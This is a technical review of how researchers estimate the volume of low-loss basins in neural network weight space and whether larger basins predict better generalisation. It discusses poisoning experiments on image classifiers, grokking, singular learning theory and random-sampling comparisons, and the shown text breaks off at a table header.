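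The remedy that Scherlis and Belrose propose is importance sampling: draw the wide directions more often than chance would, then correct for having done so. They multiply each random unit vector $u_i$ by a matrix $M$ with determinant 1, which gives $v_i=Mu_i$, and measure the radius along $v_i$:

$$\hat V=V_p\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{r(v_i/|v_i|)}{|v_i|}\right)^{p}$$

This amounts to measuring the region in stretched coordinates. The determinant condition keeps volumes unchanged, so the estimator is still unbiased. A good $M$ makes the region look more like a ball. For the ellipsoid, the ideal $M$ stretches by $\sqrt{10}$ along the wide axes and shrinks by the same factor along the narrow ones. Every direction then gives the same value, 3.16, so a single sample is enough.

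For a quadratic cost function, the ideal matrix $M$ is proportional to $H^{-1/2}$. Computing the full Hessian of a large network is impractical, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate its diagonal with the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores for each parameter. Markov's inequality makes it easy to compare choices of $M$, because the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate.

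Scherlis and Belrose tested several choices on a network with 4,810 parameters. The Hessian's diagonal, a fast approximation to it and Adam's averages all raised the estimate by similar amounts. The full Hessian, which would be ideal for an exact ellipsoid, barely helped. They found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the minimum may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. If so, the second derivatives at the region's centre do not capture the shape of its edge.

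Their estimator makes two further changes. One is to weight each point by the density $\rho$ of the initialisation distribution, so that the result is an initialisation mass and stays finite. The contribution of a direction, $r^p/p$ up to a constant, becomes

$$\int_0^{r(u)}\rho(\theta+tu)\,t^{p-1}\,dt$$

If the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the integrand peaks at a distance of roughly $\sigma\sqrt p$. A direction in which the network never changes therefore contributes about as much to the volume estimate as one in which the basin's edge lies well past that distance.

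The other change replaces the loss cutoff with a limit on how far the network's outputs move, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. This divergence is zero at the starting network by definition, so the method also works during training, before the network has reached a minimum. It needs inputs but no labels. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose used 20 text sequences.

For Pythia 31M and for a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier, the corrected estimates were several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected ones. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that drawing more directions without the correction could not feasibly have closed the gap. They describe the corrected volumes as only modestly larger over the course of Pythia's training, and the corrected and uncorrected curves moved in parallel. In one uncorrected run on the image classifier, a single outlying direction determined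 the whole estimate and raised it almost to the corrected values. At cutoffs of 10 nats or more, which allow drastic changes in behaviour, the corrected volumes were smaller than the uncorrected ones. It is unknown how far even the best estimates lie below the true volume.

### Volume as description length

The negative logarithm of a local volume can also be read as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the initialisation distribution, and the sender wants to transmit a trained network, but any network in its neighbourhood would do. Under a uniform distribution, specifying a neighbourhood that fills $1/1024$ of the space takes $\log_2 1024=10$ bits. Scherlis and Belrose derive this result from Hinton and van Camp's 1993 "bits-back" argument, in which the receiver recovers the bits the sender used to pick one network from the neighbourhood. The full description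 length adds the bits needed to encode the training data using the network. If two networks fit the data equally well, the one with the larger neighbourhood gives the shorter description, which is a precise form of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima.

On this reading, the estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Ordinary storage takes 32 bits per parameter or fewer, so this is not an efficient code. The figure may be this high because training moved the weights into regions where the initialisation distribution has little mass, or because the volume estimate is still far too low.

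### Sampling whole shells

A newer method does not use straight lines. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, average $e^{-\beta L}$ over all points at a fixed distance from a trained solution, where $L$ includes a small penalty on the weights and $\beta=100$. Points with low loss dominate this average, but uniform sampling would miss most of them. They therefore use adaptive sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with a population of random directions and increases the influence of the loss in stages. At each stage, it replaces high-loss directions with copies of low-loss ones and then moves the copies at random. Each stage changes the average only moderately, so the samples can adjust to it.

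Bae and Jeong checked the method on a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, for which they could calculate the answer in the limit of infinite size. With 32,768 directions per distance, the estimates approached the calculated curve as the number of weights rose from 40 to 320. They then applied the method to networks with about 2,500 parameters. When these were trained on random labels, the shell average fell steeply near the solution and then rose again over an intermediate range of distances, although the networks at those distances did not regain their accuracy. The radius method cannot detect such a rise, because the share of directions still inside a star domain cannot increase with distance. But a shell average also includes low-loss points that are not connected to the original solution.

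### Basins of attraction in physics

These methods don't run the optimiser, so they don't measure a basin of attraction. Physicists measure basins of attraction for packings of soft particles, which settle into one of many stable arrangements. The particles' coordinates correspond to the weights, and their energy corresponds to the loss. Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) explain the procedure in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*.

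A random walker starts at the minimum $x_0$ and proposes small steps. For every proposed point, the computer follows the path of steepest descent to see where it ends, and rejects the step if it ends at a different minimum. A spring of stiffness $s$ pulls the walker back towards $x_0$, which corresponds to a weighted volume:

$$v(s)=\int_{\text{basin}}e^{-\frac{s}{2}|x-x_0|^2}\,dx$$

With no spring, $v(0)$ is the volume of the basin. With a very stiff spring the walker never reaches the basin's edge, so $v(s)$ is a Gaussian integral with a known value. Measurements at intermediate stiffnesses connect the two:

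$$\log v(0)=\log v(s_{\max})+\frac12\int_0^{s_{\max}}\left\langle|x-x_0|^2\right\rangle_s ds$$

The quantity in angle brackets is the walker's mean squared distance from the minimum. *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015) uses this integration. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) replaces the integration with a statistical estimator that combines the samples from all the walkers and gives an error estimate.

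Most of a high-dimensional basin's volume lies in long, thin extensions, where a walker can get stuck. The walkers occasionally exchange positions so that a loosely tethered walker can return to the core and find another extension. Martiniani and colleagues studied packings of 32 spheres, with basins in 93 dimensions. For disordered packings, only about one point in $10^{30}$ lay inside the basin at the distances that held most of its volume, so random sampling would have missed it. Casiulis and Martiniani tested the method on cubes of known volume. Counting hits among $10^8$ random points failed by 30 dimensions, while the tethered walkers' estimate was still within 10% of the true volume at 500 dimensions.

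Checking whether a point is inside a cube takes almost no time, but checking whether it is inside a real basin requires a complete descent, and this must be done at every step. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, put the number of steps at about a million, and they measured volumes for at most 128 disks, or 254 dimensions. They also show why physicists cannot simply use a faster optimiser. In packings of about 64 disks or more, two popular fast optimisers almost never reached the same minimum as exact steepest descent from the same random starting point. They also overestimated the volumes of the basins measured.

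For a neural network, each of those descents would be a training run. With 64 walkers, a million steps each and a network that trains in one minute, the computation would take about 120 years of machine time. The number of walkers also has to grow with the dimension, in proportion to $p$ for the simple scheme that Casiulis and Martiniani used on cubes and to $\sqrt p$ for a better one. They mention deep networks only as a future application. Because a single interpolating minimum usually has a basin of zero volume, the test at each step would have to check whether training ends in a chosen group of solutions, using the optimiser whose basin is of interest. The effects that count as errors when fast optimisers are used in physics would then be part of the volume being measured.

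When the group is broad, a much simpler method is to train the network from many random starting points and count how often it ends in the group. If the true probability is $q$, the standard error after $K$ runs is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$, whatever the number of parameters. With $q=0.5$, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points. But a group that training reaches once in a million runs would almost certainly not appear in those 100, and the masses that Scherlis and Belrose estimate are far smaller than one in a million.

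| Method | What it estimates | Bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radii in random directions | volume of the star domain | log volume usually far too low | 50,000 passes over the data per minimum for Fan and colleagues |
| Radii with importance sampling, Gaussian weight and KL cutoff | initialisation mass of the star domain | still low, by an unknown amount | 100 to 3,000 directions; Adam already stores the averages |
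| Sequential Monte Carlo on shells | loss-weighted average at each distance | shrinks with size in the perceptron test; unknown for deeper networks | many thousands of samples per distance; networks of about 2,500 parameters so far |
| Tethered random walkers | volume of a basin of attraction | under 10% for cubes up to 500 dimensions; too high for large basins if the descent is inexact | a full descent at each of about a million steps |
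| Repeated training | effective basin size of a group of solutions | none, but rare groups never appear | one training run per sample |

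## Do larger basins contain networks that generalise better?

Testing whether larger basins contain networks that generalise better requires solutions that fit the same training data equally well but differ widely in test error. Ordinary training rarely produces such solutions. When Wu and colleagues trained networks from four distributions of initial weights, with six runs each, average test accuracy stayed near 99% on MNIST and between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10. Early experiments therefore deliberately produced solutions that generalised poorly, and these had far smaller basins than normally trained networks. In later work comparing networks trained on different amounts of correct data, those with smaller basins generalised better.

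### Deliberately bad solutions

The usual method is poisoning, which means training a network to get the training set right and other examples wrong. Wu and colleagues kept 512 images as their training set, put wrong labels on other images from the original training data, and minimised

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\gamma\,L_{\text{wrong}}(\theta)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the mislabelled images. By varying $\gamma$ and the number of mislabelled images, they obtained solutions with about 100% training accuracy and a wide range of test accuracies. Instead of measuring volumes, they used the Hessian as a stand-in. In a network with 3,781 parameters, the bad solutions had much larger leading eigenvalues than the good ones. For a network with about half a million parameters, they could afford only an estimate of the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which gave the same pattern.

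They also offered a theoretical reason. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(b_k^\top x+c_k)$, they proved that

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2\le\|B\|_F^4+\|I_c\|_F^2$$

The left side of the inequality measures how steeply the output varies with the input, which Wu and colleagues use as their measure of complexity. The matrix $B$ holds the weights $b_k$, and when the training error is near zero, $I_c$ roughly matches the curvature with respect to the biases $c_k$. A complicated function with small weights must therefore have high curvature. The inequality does not rule out simple functions with high curvature, so it does not imply their conclusion that simple functions lie in flat regions.

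Huang and colleagues measured basins directly, using radii in random directions. Their poisoned loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\big\langle-\log q\big\rangle_{\text{train}}+\beta\,\big\langle-\log(1-q)\big\rangle_{\text{poison}}$$

where $q$ is the network's probability for the correct label, the angle brackets are averages, and $\beta$ is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set. The second term is small when the network gets the poison examples wrong. They applied this to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that includes 531,000 extra images for use as poison. Two copies of ResNet-18 with the same initial weights and training settings, apart from $\beta$, both reached 100% training accuracy. The normal one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. Across four runs at various values of $\beta$, test accuracy fell together with basin volume, and the good basins were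 at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones.

A small difference in width is enough to produce that ratio. The version of ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues describe for CIFAR-10 has 269,722 parameters. In that many dimensions, a region 9% wider in every direction has $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a flat minimum has a wide margin. Changing the weights moves the boundary between classes, and the training points stay correctly classified only if the boundary was far from them. On a two-dimensional spiral task, the poisoned network's boundary wound tightly around individual points, so small changes in the weights would misclassify them. This suggests that training should fail to find the correct rule when that rule has a thin margin. To test this, they took a task in which a circular boundary separates concentric rings of red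 and blue points, and narrowed the gap between the inner rings. SGD no longer found the circle. In the two runs they show, it found irregular boundaries far from most of the points.

### What poisoning can establish

Poisoning proves that bad interpolating solutions exist and that distance does not explain why ordinary training misses them. Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from the weights at every tenth epoch of a normal SGD run on the spiral task (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Each time, it reached a nearby solution with test accuracy below 53%, where chance is 50%.

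The poisoning experiment does not show that poor generalisation makes a basin small. A poisoned network has to fit both the training set and a large set of wrong labels. Few parameter settings do both, so its basin may be small however well it generalises. A fair control would be a network that fits the same number of extra examples with correct labels.

The comparison is also between individual basins, but the chance of finding a bad solution depends on the combined size of all the bad basins. There are about $10^{9{,}500}$ ways to give wrong labels to 10,000 images from ten classes. If a network could realise a large share of these labellings in separate basins, the number of basins would offset most of a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude. The result may also not carry over to solutions that ordinary training produces, because the difference between 97.1% and 28.2% is extreme. The Hessian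 measure that Wu and colleagues used could not separate minima with similar test accuracy.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment on a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network again had the smaller local volume, with or without their correction for uneven widths. The result was the same on held-out images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. Measuring volume could therefore reveal the poisoning without test labels or access to the poison set.

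For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term slowed learning at first, and that volume falls as a network learns. A half-trained network can therefore have a large volume because it has learned little, so the comparison makes sense only between networks with similarly low training loss.

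### Language models

The evidence from language models comes from a single network, Pythia 31M, which Scherlis and Belrose followed through its training checkpoints. Its local volume dropped quickly at the start and then declined smoothly. They had predicted a decline, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. They did not compare language models that fit their training text equally well but generalise differently, so it remains untested whether local volume distinguishes language models that generalise well from those that generalise poorly.

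The description-length argument is compatible with both a decline in volume during learning and a smaller volume for poisoned networks, because the total also counts the bits needed to encode the data. Suppose further training adds a million bits to the precision needed in the weights but removes five million bits from the encoding of the text. The later model compresses better, even though its neighbourhood is $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times smaller. A poisoned network also needs extra bits, but it uses them to memorise wrong answers, which does not shorten the encoding of the real data. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis and say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research.

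### More data, smaller basins

Fan and colleagues made the missing comparison using correctly labelled data. They took networks that were trained on different amounts of data but all fit the smallest dataset, and measured their basins using only the loss on that dataset. If larger basins meant better generalisation, the networks trained on the most data should have had the largest basins.

The networks with larger basins generalised worse. On 60 MNIST images, networks trained on just those images had much larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000, but their average test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the full-data networks. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where a fully connected network scored 19.7% after training on 50 images and 52.8% after training on 50,000. Lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 did not change the pattern.

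They repeated the poisoning experiment by adding mislabelled images to sets of 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding even about 3% more data, all mislabelled, noticeably shrank the basins, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs. Small amounts of mislabelled data appeared to shrink a basin more than the same amount of correct data, so the earlier poisoning results were due partly to the wrong labels and not only to the extra examples.

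On the image tasks, the network trained on a given dataset nearly always had the largest basin in that dataset's loss landscape. When the dataset grew, the loss of networks not trained on the new data quickly rose above the cutoff, so their measured basin volume fell to zero. A network trained on the larger dataset then had the largest basin among those that remained. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on little data misses the better solutions because their basins are small, and that adding data eliminates the solutions with larger basins.

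They also measured each network on its own training set and found that basin size follows a power law across three orders of magnitude of dataset size. If $r_{\max}$ is the longest radius measured and $D$ is the number of training examples, then

$$r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha},\qquad V\propto D^{\alpha p}$$

with $\alpha$ negative, so log volume falls in a straight line against the logarithm of dataset size. For their main MNIST network, $\alpha=-0.18$. Doubling the data shortens the longest radius by about 12%, which in 235,000 dimensions reduces the volume by about 13,000 orders of magnitude. Merely doubling a correctly labelled dataset can thus change volume by as much as the smallest gap that Huang and colleagues report between good and bad SVHN networks.

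| Network | $\alpha$ | Longest radius after a tenfold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 66% of its former length | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 82% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 46% | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 58% | 23.0%, 75.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 42% | 63.9%, 88.2% |

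On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network generalises better and its basin shrinks more slowly as training examples are added. Fan and colleagues suggest that a better-suited architecture makes the small-data loss landscape more like the full-data one, so new examples change it less. However, the exponent depends partly on how the basin is measured. For the main MNIST network it is −0.18, but it becomes −0.26 when the loss cutoff is lowered to 0.01, and −0.09 when directions are not rescaled by filter norm.

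The pattern is weaker outside image classification. On the spiral task and on modular arithmetic, the network trained on a fairly large dataset sometimes had a smaller basin than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues point out that many small basins can together take up more space than one large basin, so training could still favour solutions with more total volume. However, they did not count the basins, and the differences in basin size on these tasks were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Their results therefore do not show whether total volume explains which solutions training finds on these tasks.

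### Batch size and sharpness-aware minimisation

When Fan and colleagues held the training set fixed, they found the traditional relation between larger basins and better generalisation. On MNIST, smaller batches gave larger basins and higher test accuracy, consistent with the earlier sharpness results of Keskar and colleagues. Sharpness-aware minimisation also gave larger basins than ordinary training, and modestly higher accuracy. The gains were largest on the spiral task with little data. On MNIST, sharpness-aware minimisation raised accuracy from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 training images, and from 97.7% to 97.8% with all 60,000.

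A smaller basin can accompany either better or worse generalisation, because basin size depends on both how much the network has fitted and how efficiently it has fitted it. Suppose several networks all fit the same 100 examples, and we measure their basins on those examples alone. Suppose also that fitting each extra correct example shrinks the basin by a factor of 10, and fitting each extra wrong one shrinks it by a factor of 1,000. A network trained on 50 extra correct examples then has a basin $10^{50}$ times smaller than one trained on only the original 100, but it generalises better. A network trained on 50 extra wrong examples has a basin $10^{150}$ times smaller, and it generalises worse than both.

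In description-length terms, two networks trained on the same examples with different batch sizes or optimisers encode the training labels about equally well, so the one whose weights need less precision has the shorter total description. A network trained on more data has also learned information that is absent from the small dataset. It needs more precise weights to store that information, which does not help on the small training set but does help on test data.

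Even with the data fixed, basin size is only a rough guide to test accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained networks from 50 random initialisations on each of several fixed datasets and found a noisy link between basin volume and test accuracy. The strength of the link depended on the task and the amount of data, and it was stronger when the networks varied more in accuracy. They suggest that basin size matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the task but small enough that different runs still reach different accuracies. On MNIST, a thousand times more data raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, far more than the few tenths of a point added by sharpness-aware minimisation.

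### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early and generalises only after much more training. A single run on a fixed dataset therefore provides both poorly and well generalising solutions to compare. If training worked like a random walk that eventually settled in a large basin of networks that generalise well, basin volume should rise when test accuracy does.

Fan and colleagues found the reverse in a network with one hidden layer that learned arithmetic modulo 97 from about 33% of all possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and basin volume shrank greatly. The volume fell steadily even while test accuracy was flat. It also fell steadily in runs with 30% and 31% of the examples. Extra training on MNIST changed neither volume nor accuracy much, so longer training does not always shrink basins.

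This is hard to explain with a description length that counts only the precision of the weights, because the training data is the same throughout. Earlier studies of modular arithmetic suggest that the final network uses a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the numbers. Fan and colleagues therefore argue that a network can implement a simple algorithm while occupying a small region of parameter space. A code that exploited the rule could be short even though the weights need high precision.

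Cullen and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly volume shrinks as the loss cutoff approaches zero. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy increased sharply. They interpret the fall as a move towards more degenerate minima with higher volume.

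This interpretation rests on the measured curve, because Cullen and colleagues' exact formulas do not determine which solution should have the lower coefficient. For a network of this size, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for a generic generalising solution. The memorisation figure assumes a frozen first layer, so the two are not directly comparable. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained network may effectively use fewer hidden units, which would lower the figure for generalisation.

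Part of the disagreement may come from what each method measures. A lower coefficient guarantees a larger volume only at sufficiently small cutoffs, whereas Fan and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.01. Random directions also respond strongly to steep ones. In a quadratic bowl with many dimensions, a typical radius satisfies

$$r^2\approx\frac{2\varepsilon p}{\operatorname{tr}H}$$

so an estimate based on random radii depends mostly on the Hessian trace. In the runs by Cullen and colleagues, the trace and the coefficient fell together during the transition. Once accuracy had levelled off, the trace began to rise while the coefficient kept falling. In that late phase, a random-radius estimate could shrink even as the minimum became more degenerate.

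That does not explain the shrinkage that Fan and colleagues saw before and during the improvement in accuracy. The two groups used different tasks and training settings, and neither measured both quantities on the same run, so it is unclear whether generalising solutions in grokking have larger or smaller basins. The answer may depend on the cutoff.

### The dispute over basin broadness

Basin size also became a popular topic on alignment forums. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* examined the gradients of a network's outputs on individual training examples. When these gradients are linearly dependent, the Hessian has lower rank and the basin has more flat directions. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) connected broadness to the features a network computes. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* later argued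 that broadness is an indirect way to study something one can examine directly.

The argument starts from what the Hessian is made of. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples. At an interpolating minimum, with half the squared error as the loss,

$$H=\frac1N J^\top J$$

Away from such a minimum, the Hessian has a further term that combines the errors with the second derivatives of the network's outputs. According to the post, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs are uninteresting because they mainly measure how far the predictions are from the labels, whereas $J$ is much more informative because it measures how each output responds to the weights. The product $JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for predicting how a network generalises. In a linear model, $J$ is the input data, which is why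 the Hessian could not distinguish between solutions in the earlier linear example.

The matrices $J^\top J$ and $JJ^\top$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a volume computed from the Hessian depends on the kernel's eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. For example, two kernels could respond to the same two patterns in the data, with strengths 10 and 1 in one kernel and 1 and 10 in the other. Both would imply the same basin volume, but gradient descent would learn a different pattern first in each. If only one of these patterns holds on new data, we cannot use the volume to predict which network will generalise better.

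This is a strong objection to broadness as a summary of the Hessian. But the post presents no experiments, and its argument does not cover volumes measured at a finite distance, where the loss is no longer quadratic. Both Fan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measured such volumes, which could contain information that $J$ at the minimum lacks.

A reply to the post argued for singular learning theory. It accepted the intuition behind broad basins but said that second derivatives cannot capture it. For the one-parameter loss $w^{2k}$, the second derivative at zero is zero for every $k$ above 1, but the learning coefficient is $1/(2k)$, which keeps falling as the basin broadens. With a loss cutoff of $10^{-6}$, the basin is 0.002 wide for $k=1$, 0.063 for $k=2$ and 0.2 for $k=3$. The theory can also be used to calculate how much extra loss a lower coefficient can offset for a Bayesian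 learner with enough data. According to the reply, this large-data behaviour already appears at around 200 examples, and Bayesian quantities remain relevant to ordinary training even though it is not Bayesian.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* disputes how far that limit applies to real networks. The theory fixes the number of parameters while the number of examples grows, and a network with many parameters could need exponentially many examples to approach the limit. A small extra term in the loss can also break exact degeneracy. For example, the loss $w^4+10^{-6}w^2$ behaves like $w^4$ at most practical cutoffs, with a coefficient of $\tfrac14$. Below a cutoff of about $10^{-12}$, the quadratic term takes over and the coefficient becomes $\tfrac12$. The limit therefore gives a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, which doesn't describe the basin at those practical cutoffs.

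For its main example, modular addition, the post cites a mean-field analysis that treats each neuron's input weights as random draws from a common distribution. Experiments confirmed the analysis's predictions for Bayesian learning. In that analysis, the quantity corresponding to basin volume comes mainly from the spread of weights across many neurons, and no basin around a singular point controls it. The post still describes the measurements made under the name of singular learning theory as valuable, including evidence that the estimated coefficient tracks the complexity of memorising and generalising solutions. It argues against treating them as confirmation of the theory's limit. On this view, the falling coefficient that Cullen and colleagues measured can be a useful signal of generalisation, but it need not mean the network has moved to a larger basin.

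Both sides of this exchange concentrate on Bayesian learning, where the probability of a region depends on its prior mass and its loss. Gradient descent must also reach the region by following a path into it. *kh's shortform* illustrates this with two craters whose deepest points have identical surroundings. One crater has a valley descending into it, so it drains a much larger area. Any measure computed near the bottom gives the same result for both craters, but gradient descent from a random starting point is far more likely to end in the one with the valley.

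## Can volume alone explain generalisation, without gradient descent?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-training-loss region, whatever the optimiser. In Fan and colleagues' probabilistic version, gradient descent is about as likely to reach a given test loss as parameters chosen at random from those with similarly low training loss. Only total volumes matter to the hypothesis, so measurements around single solutions cannot settle the question.

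By the earlier identity, the hypothesis holds if training raises the probability density by about the same average factor for low-loss solutions that generalise well as for those that generalise badly. Scherlis and Belrose call the strongest version of the hypothesis unrealistic, so the practical question is how much the optimiser contributes to generalisation beyond the effect of volume.

### Guess and Check

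Guess and Check removes the optimiser. It draws every weight at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. The resulting network is a random sample from all the networks that fit the data, weighted by the prior. Comparing many such samples with trained networks tests whether volume alone can explain generalisation, without having to find or measure basins.

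The procedure works only for tiny datasets. Coin flips would label all 32 examples in a two-class dataset correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten classes, randomly guessing the labels of 30 examples correctly would take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) applied Guess and Check to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and each weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks found this way did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models, even though a network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

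Chiang and colleagues got that result by comparing random and trained networks only within the same bin of training loss. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses. But the volume hypothesis is about typical networks that fit the training data. If SGD regularly reaches low-loss solutions that random draws seldom find, that is an effect of the optimiser, and comparing within bins hides it.

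For more examples and more classes, they switched to other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. They note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves through weight space in small steps does not necessarily find solutions in proportion to their volume.

### Initialisation and loss normalisation

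Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the initialisation had made SGD generalise worse. Starting weights between −1 and 1 give LeNet very large outputs. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the images.

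To test this, they used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, test accuracy averaged 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With smaller starting weights, such as those of the standard Kaiming initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy did not change, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not affect which class the network picks.

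They also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training raised their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary training. So networks that generalise this well exist throughout weight space, but they are only a small share of those that fit the data.

Binning networks by loss posed a separate problem. Once a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights drives the cross-entropy loss towards zero without changing any predictions, so losses are comparable only after normalisation. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Peleg and Hein divided them by an estimate of the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input, which relates the loss to the distance between the examples and the decision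 boundary. The product of norms overestimates this rate by an amount that depends on the weight matrices' rank, so it can mislead when networks differ in width. Guessed networks improved with width within bins of the first measure but got worse within bins of the second.

Average test accuracy over all networks that fit the training data does not depend on either normalisation. By that measure, wider networks did better under SGD and about the same under Guess and Check, apart from a slight gain for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. Adding depth consistently lowered accuracy under Guess and Check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged under SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, since it found networks with larger margins, and the harm from depth to the architecture.

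These results all come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples. In the test with 16 images, random sampling alone reached 82.8% accuracy, about 33 points above the 50% expected by chance, compared with about 46 points above chance for well-initialised SGD.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

For larger training sets, researchers have used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics published in 2001. It estimates how many states a system has at each energy, including energies that random sampling would almost never reach. For a network, it estimates $g(A,Q)$, the volume of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

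A small example shows the principle. Ten binary weights, each +1 or −1, have 1,024 possible settings, of which 252 have five positive weights and only one has ten. A walk that flips weights at random therefore visits the first group 252 times as often as the second. Suppose the walk instead accepts a move with probability $\min(1,\,g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, where $g$ is the number of settings with a given count of positive weights. It then spends equal time at every count. The difficulty is that $g$ is the unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it along the way:

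1. Set $g=1$ for every pair of accuracies, and set a factor $f$ to $e\approx2.718$.
2. Propose a small change to the weights, such as flipping a few of them, and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\!\big(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$.
4. Multiply $g$ at the current accuracies by $f$, whether or not the weights changed, and record a visit there. This makes the walk less likely to return.
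5. When the visits are spread almost evenly, for instance when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average, reset the visit counts and replace $f$ with $\sqrt f$.
6. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

The result is correct up to a constant factor, which is enough to find the test accuracy at which the volume of networks that fit the training data peaks.

### High-entropy networks

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used this algorithm on a small network and a two-dimensional spiral task. Among settings with zero training error, those at the peak had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

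In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks and combined it with molecular dynamics, which simulates the parameters as moving particles. They define entropy as the logarithm of volume. At a given training loss, they compared the test accuracy at which entropy was highest with the accuracy that SGD reached. At low training loss, the high-entropy networks generally did better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

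In these experiments, gradient descent usually did worse than random sampling would. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in grokking. Its explanation is that gradient-based training lowers the loss too fast and gets stuck among solutions that do not generalise, as a liquid turns to glass when it cools too quickly. An experimental optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling eliminated the delay before generalisation.

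### From 30 to 600 training examples

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the amount of training data explains why Peleg and Hein found random networks worse than SGD-trained ones while Yang and colleagues found them better. They estimated $g(A,Q)$ for networks with binary weights, where volume is the number of weight settings. The base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubles the hidden layer.

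The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images, split evenly across the ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. To save computation, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. Several walkers covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged settings. For the two larger training sets, each run took between 274 and 645 hours.

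The number of weight settings with no training errors peaks at one test accuracy and falls so steeply on both sides that a network picked at random from these settings would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value. The table compares this accuracy with that of the same networks trained by a form of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. Each cell gives the values for 30, 300 and 600 training images.

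| Data and model | Random sampling, test accuracy (%) | Lead of GD (points) | Lead of SGD (points) |
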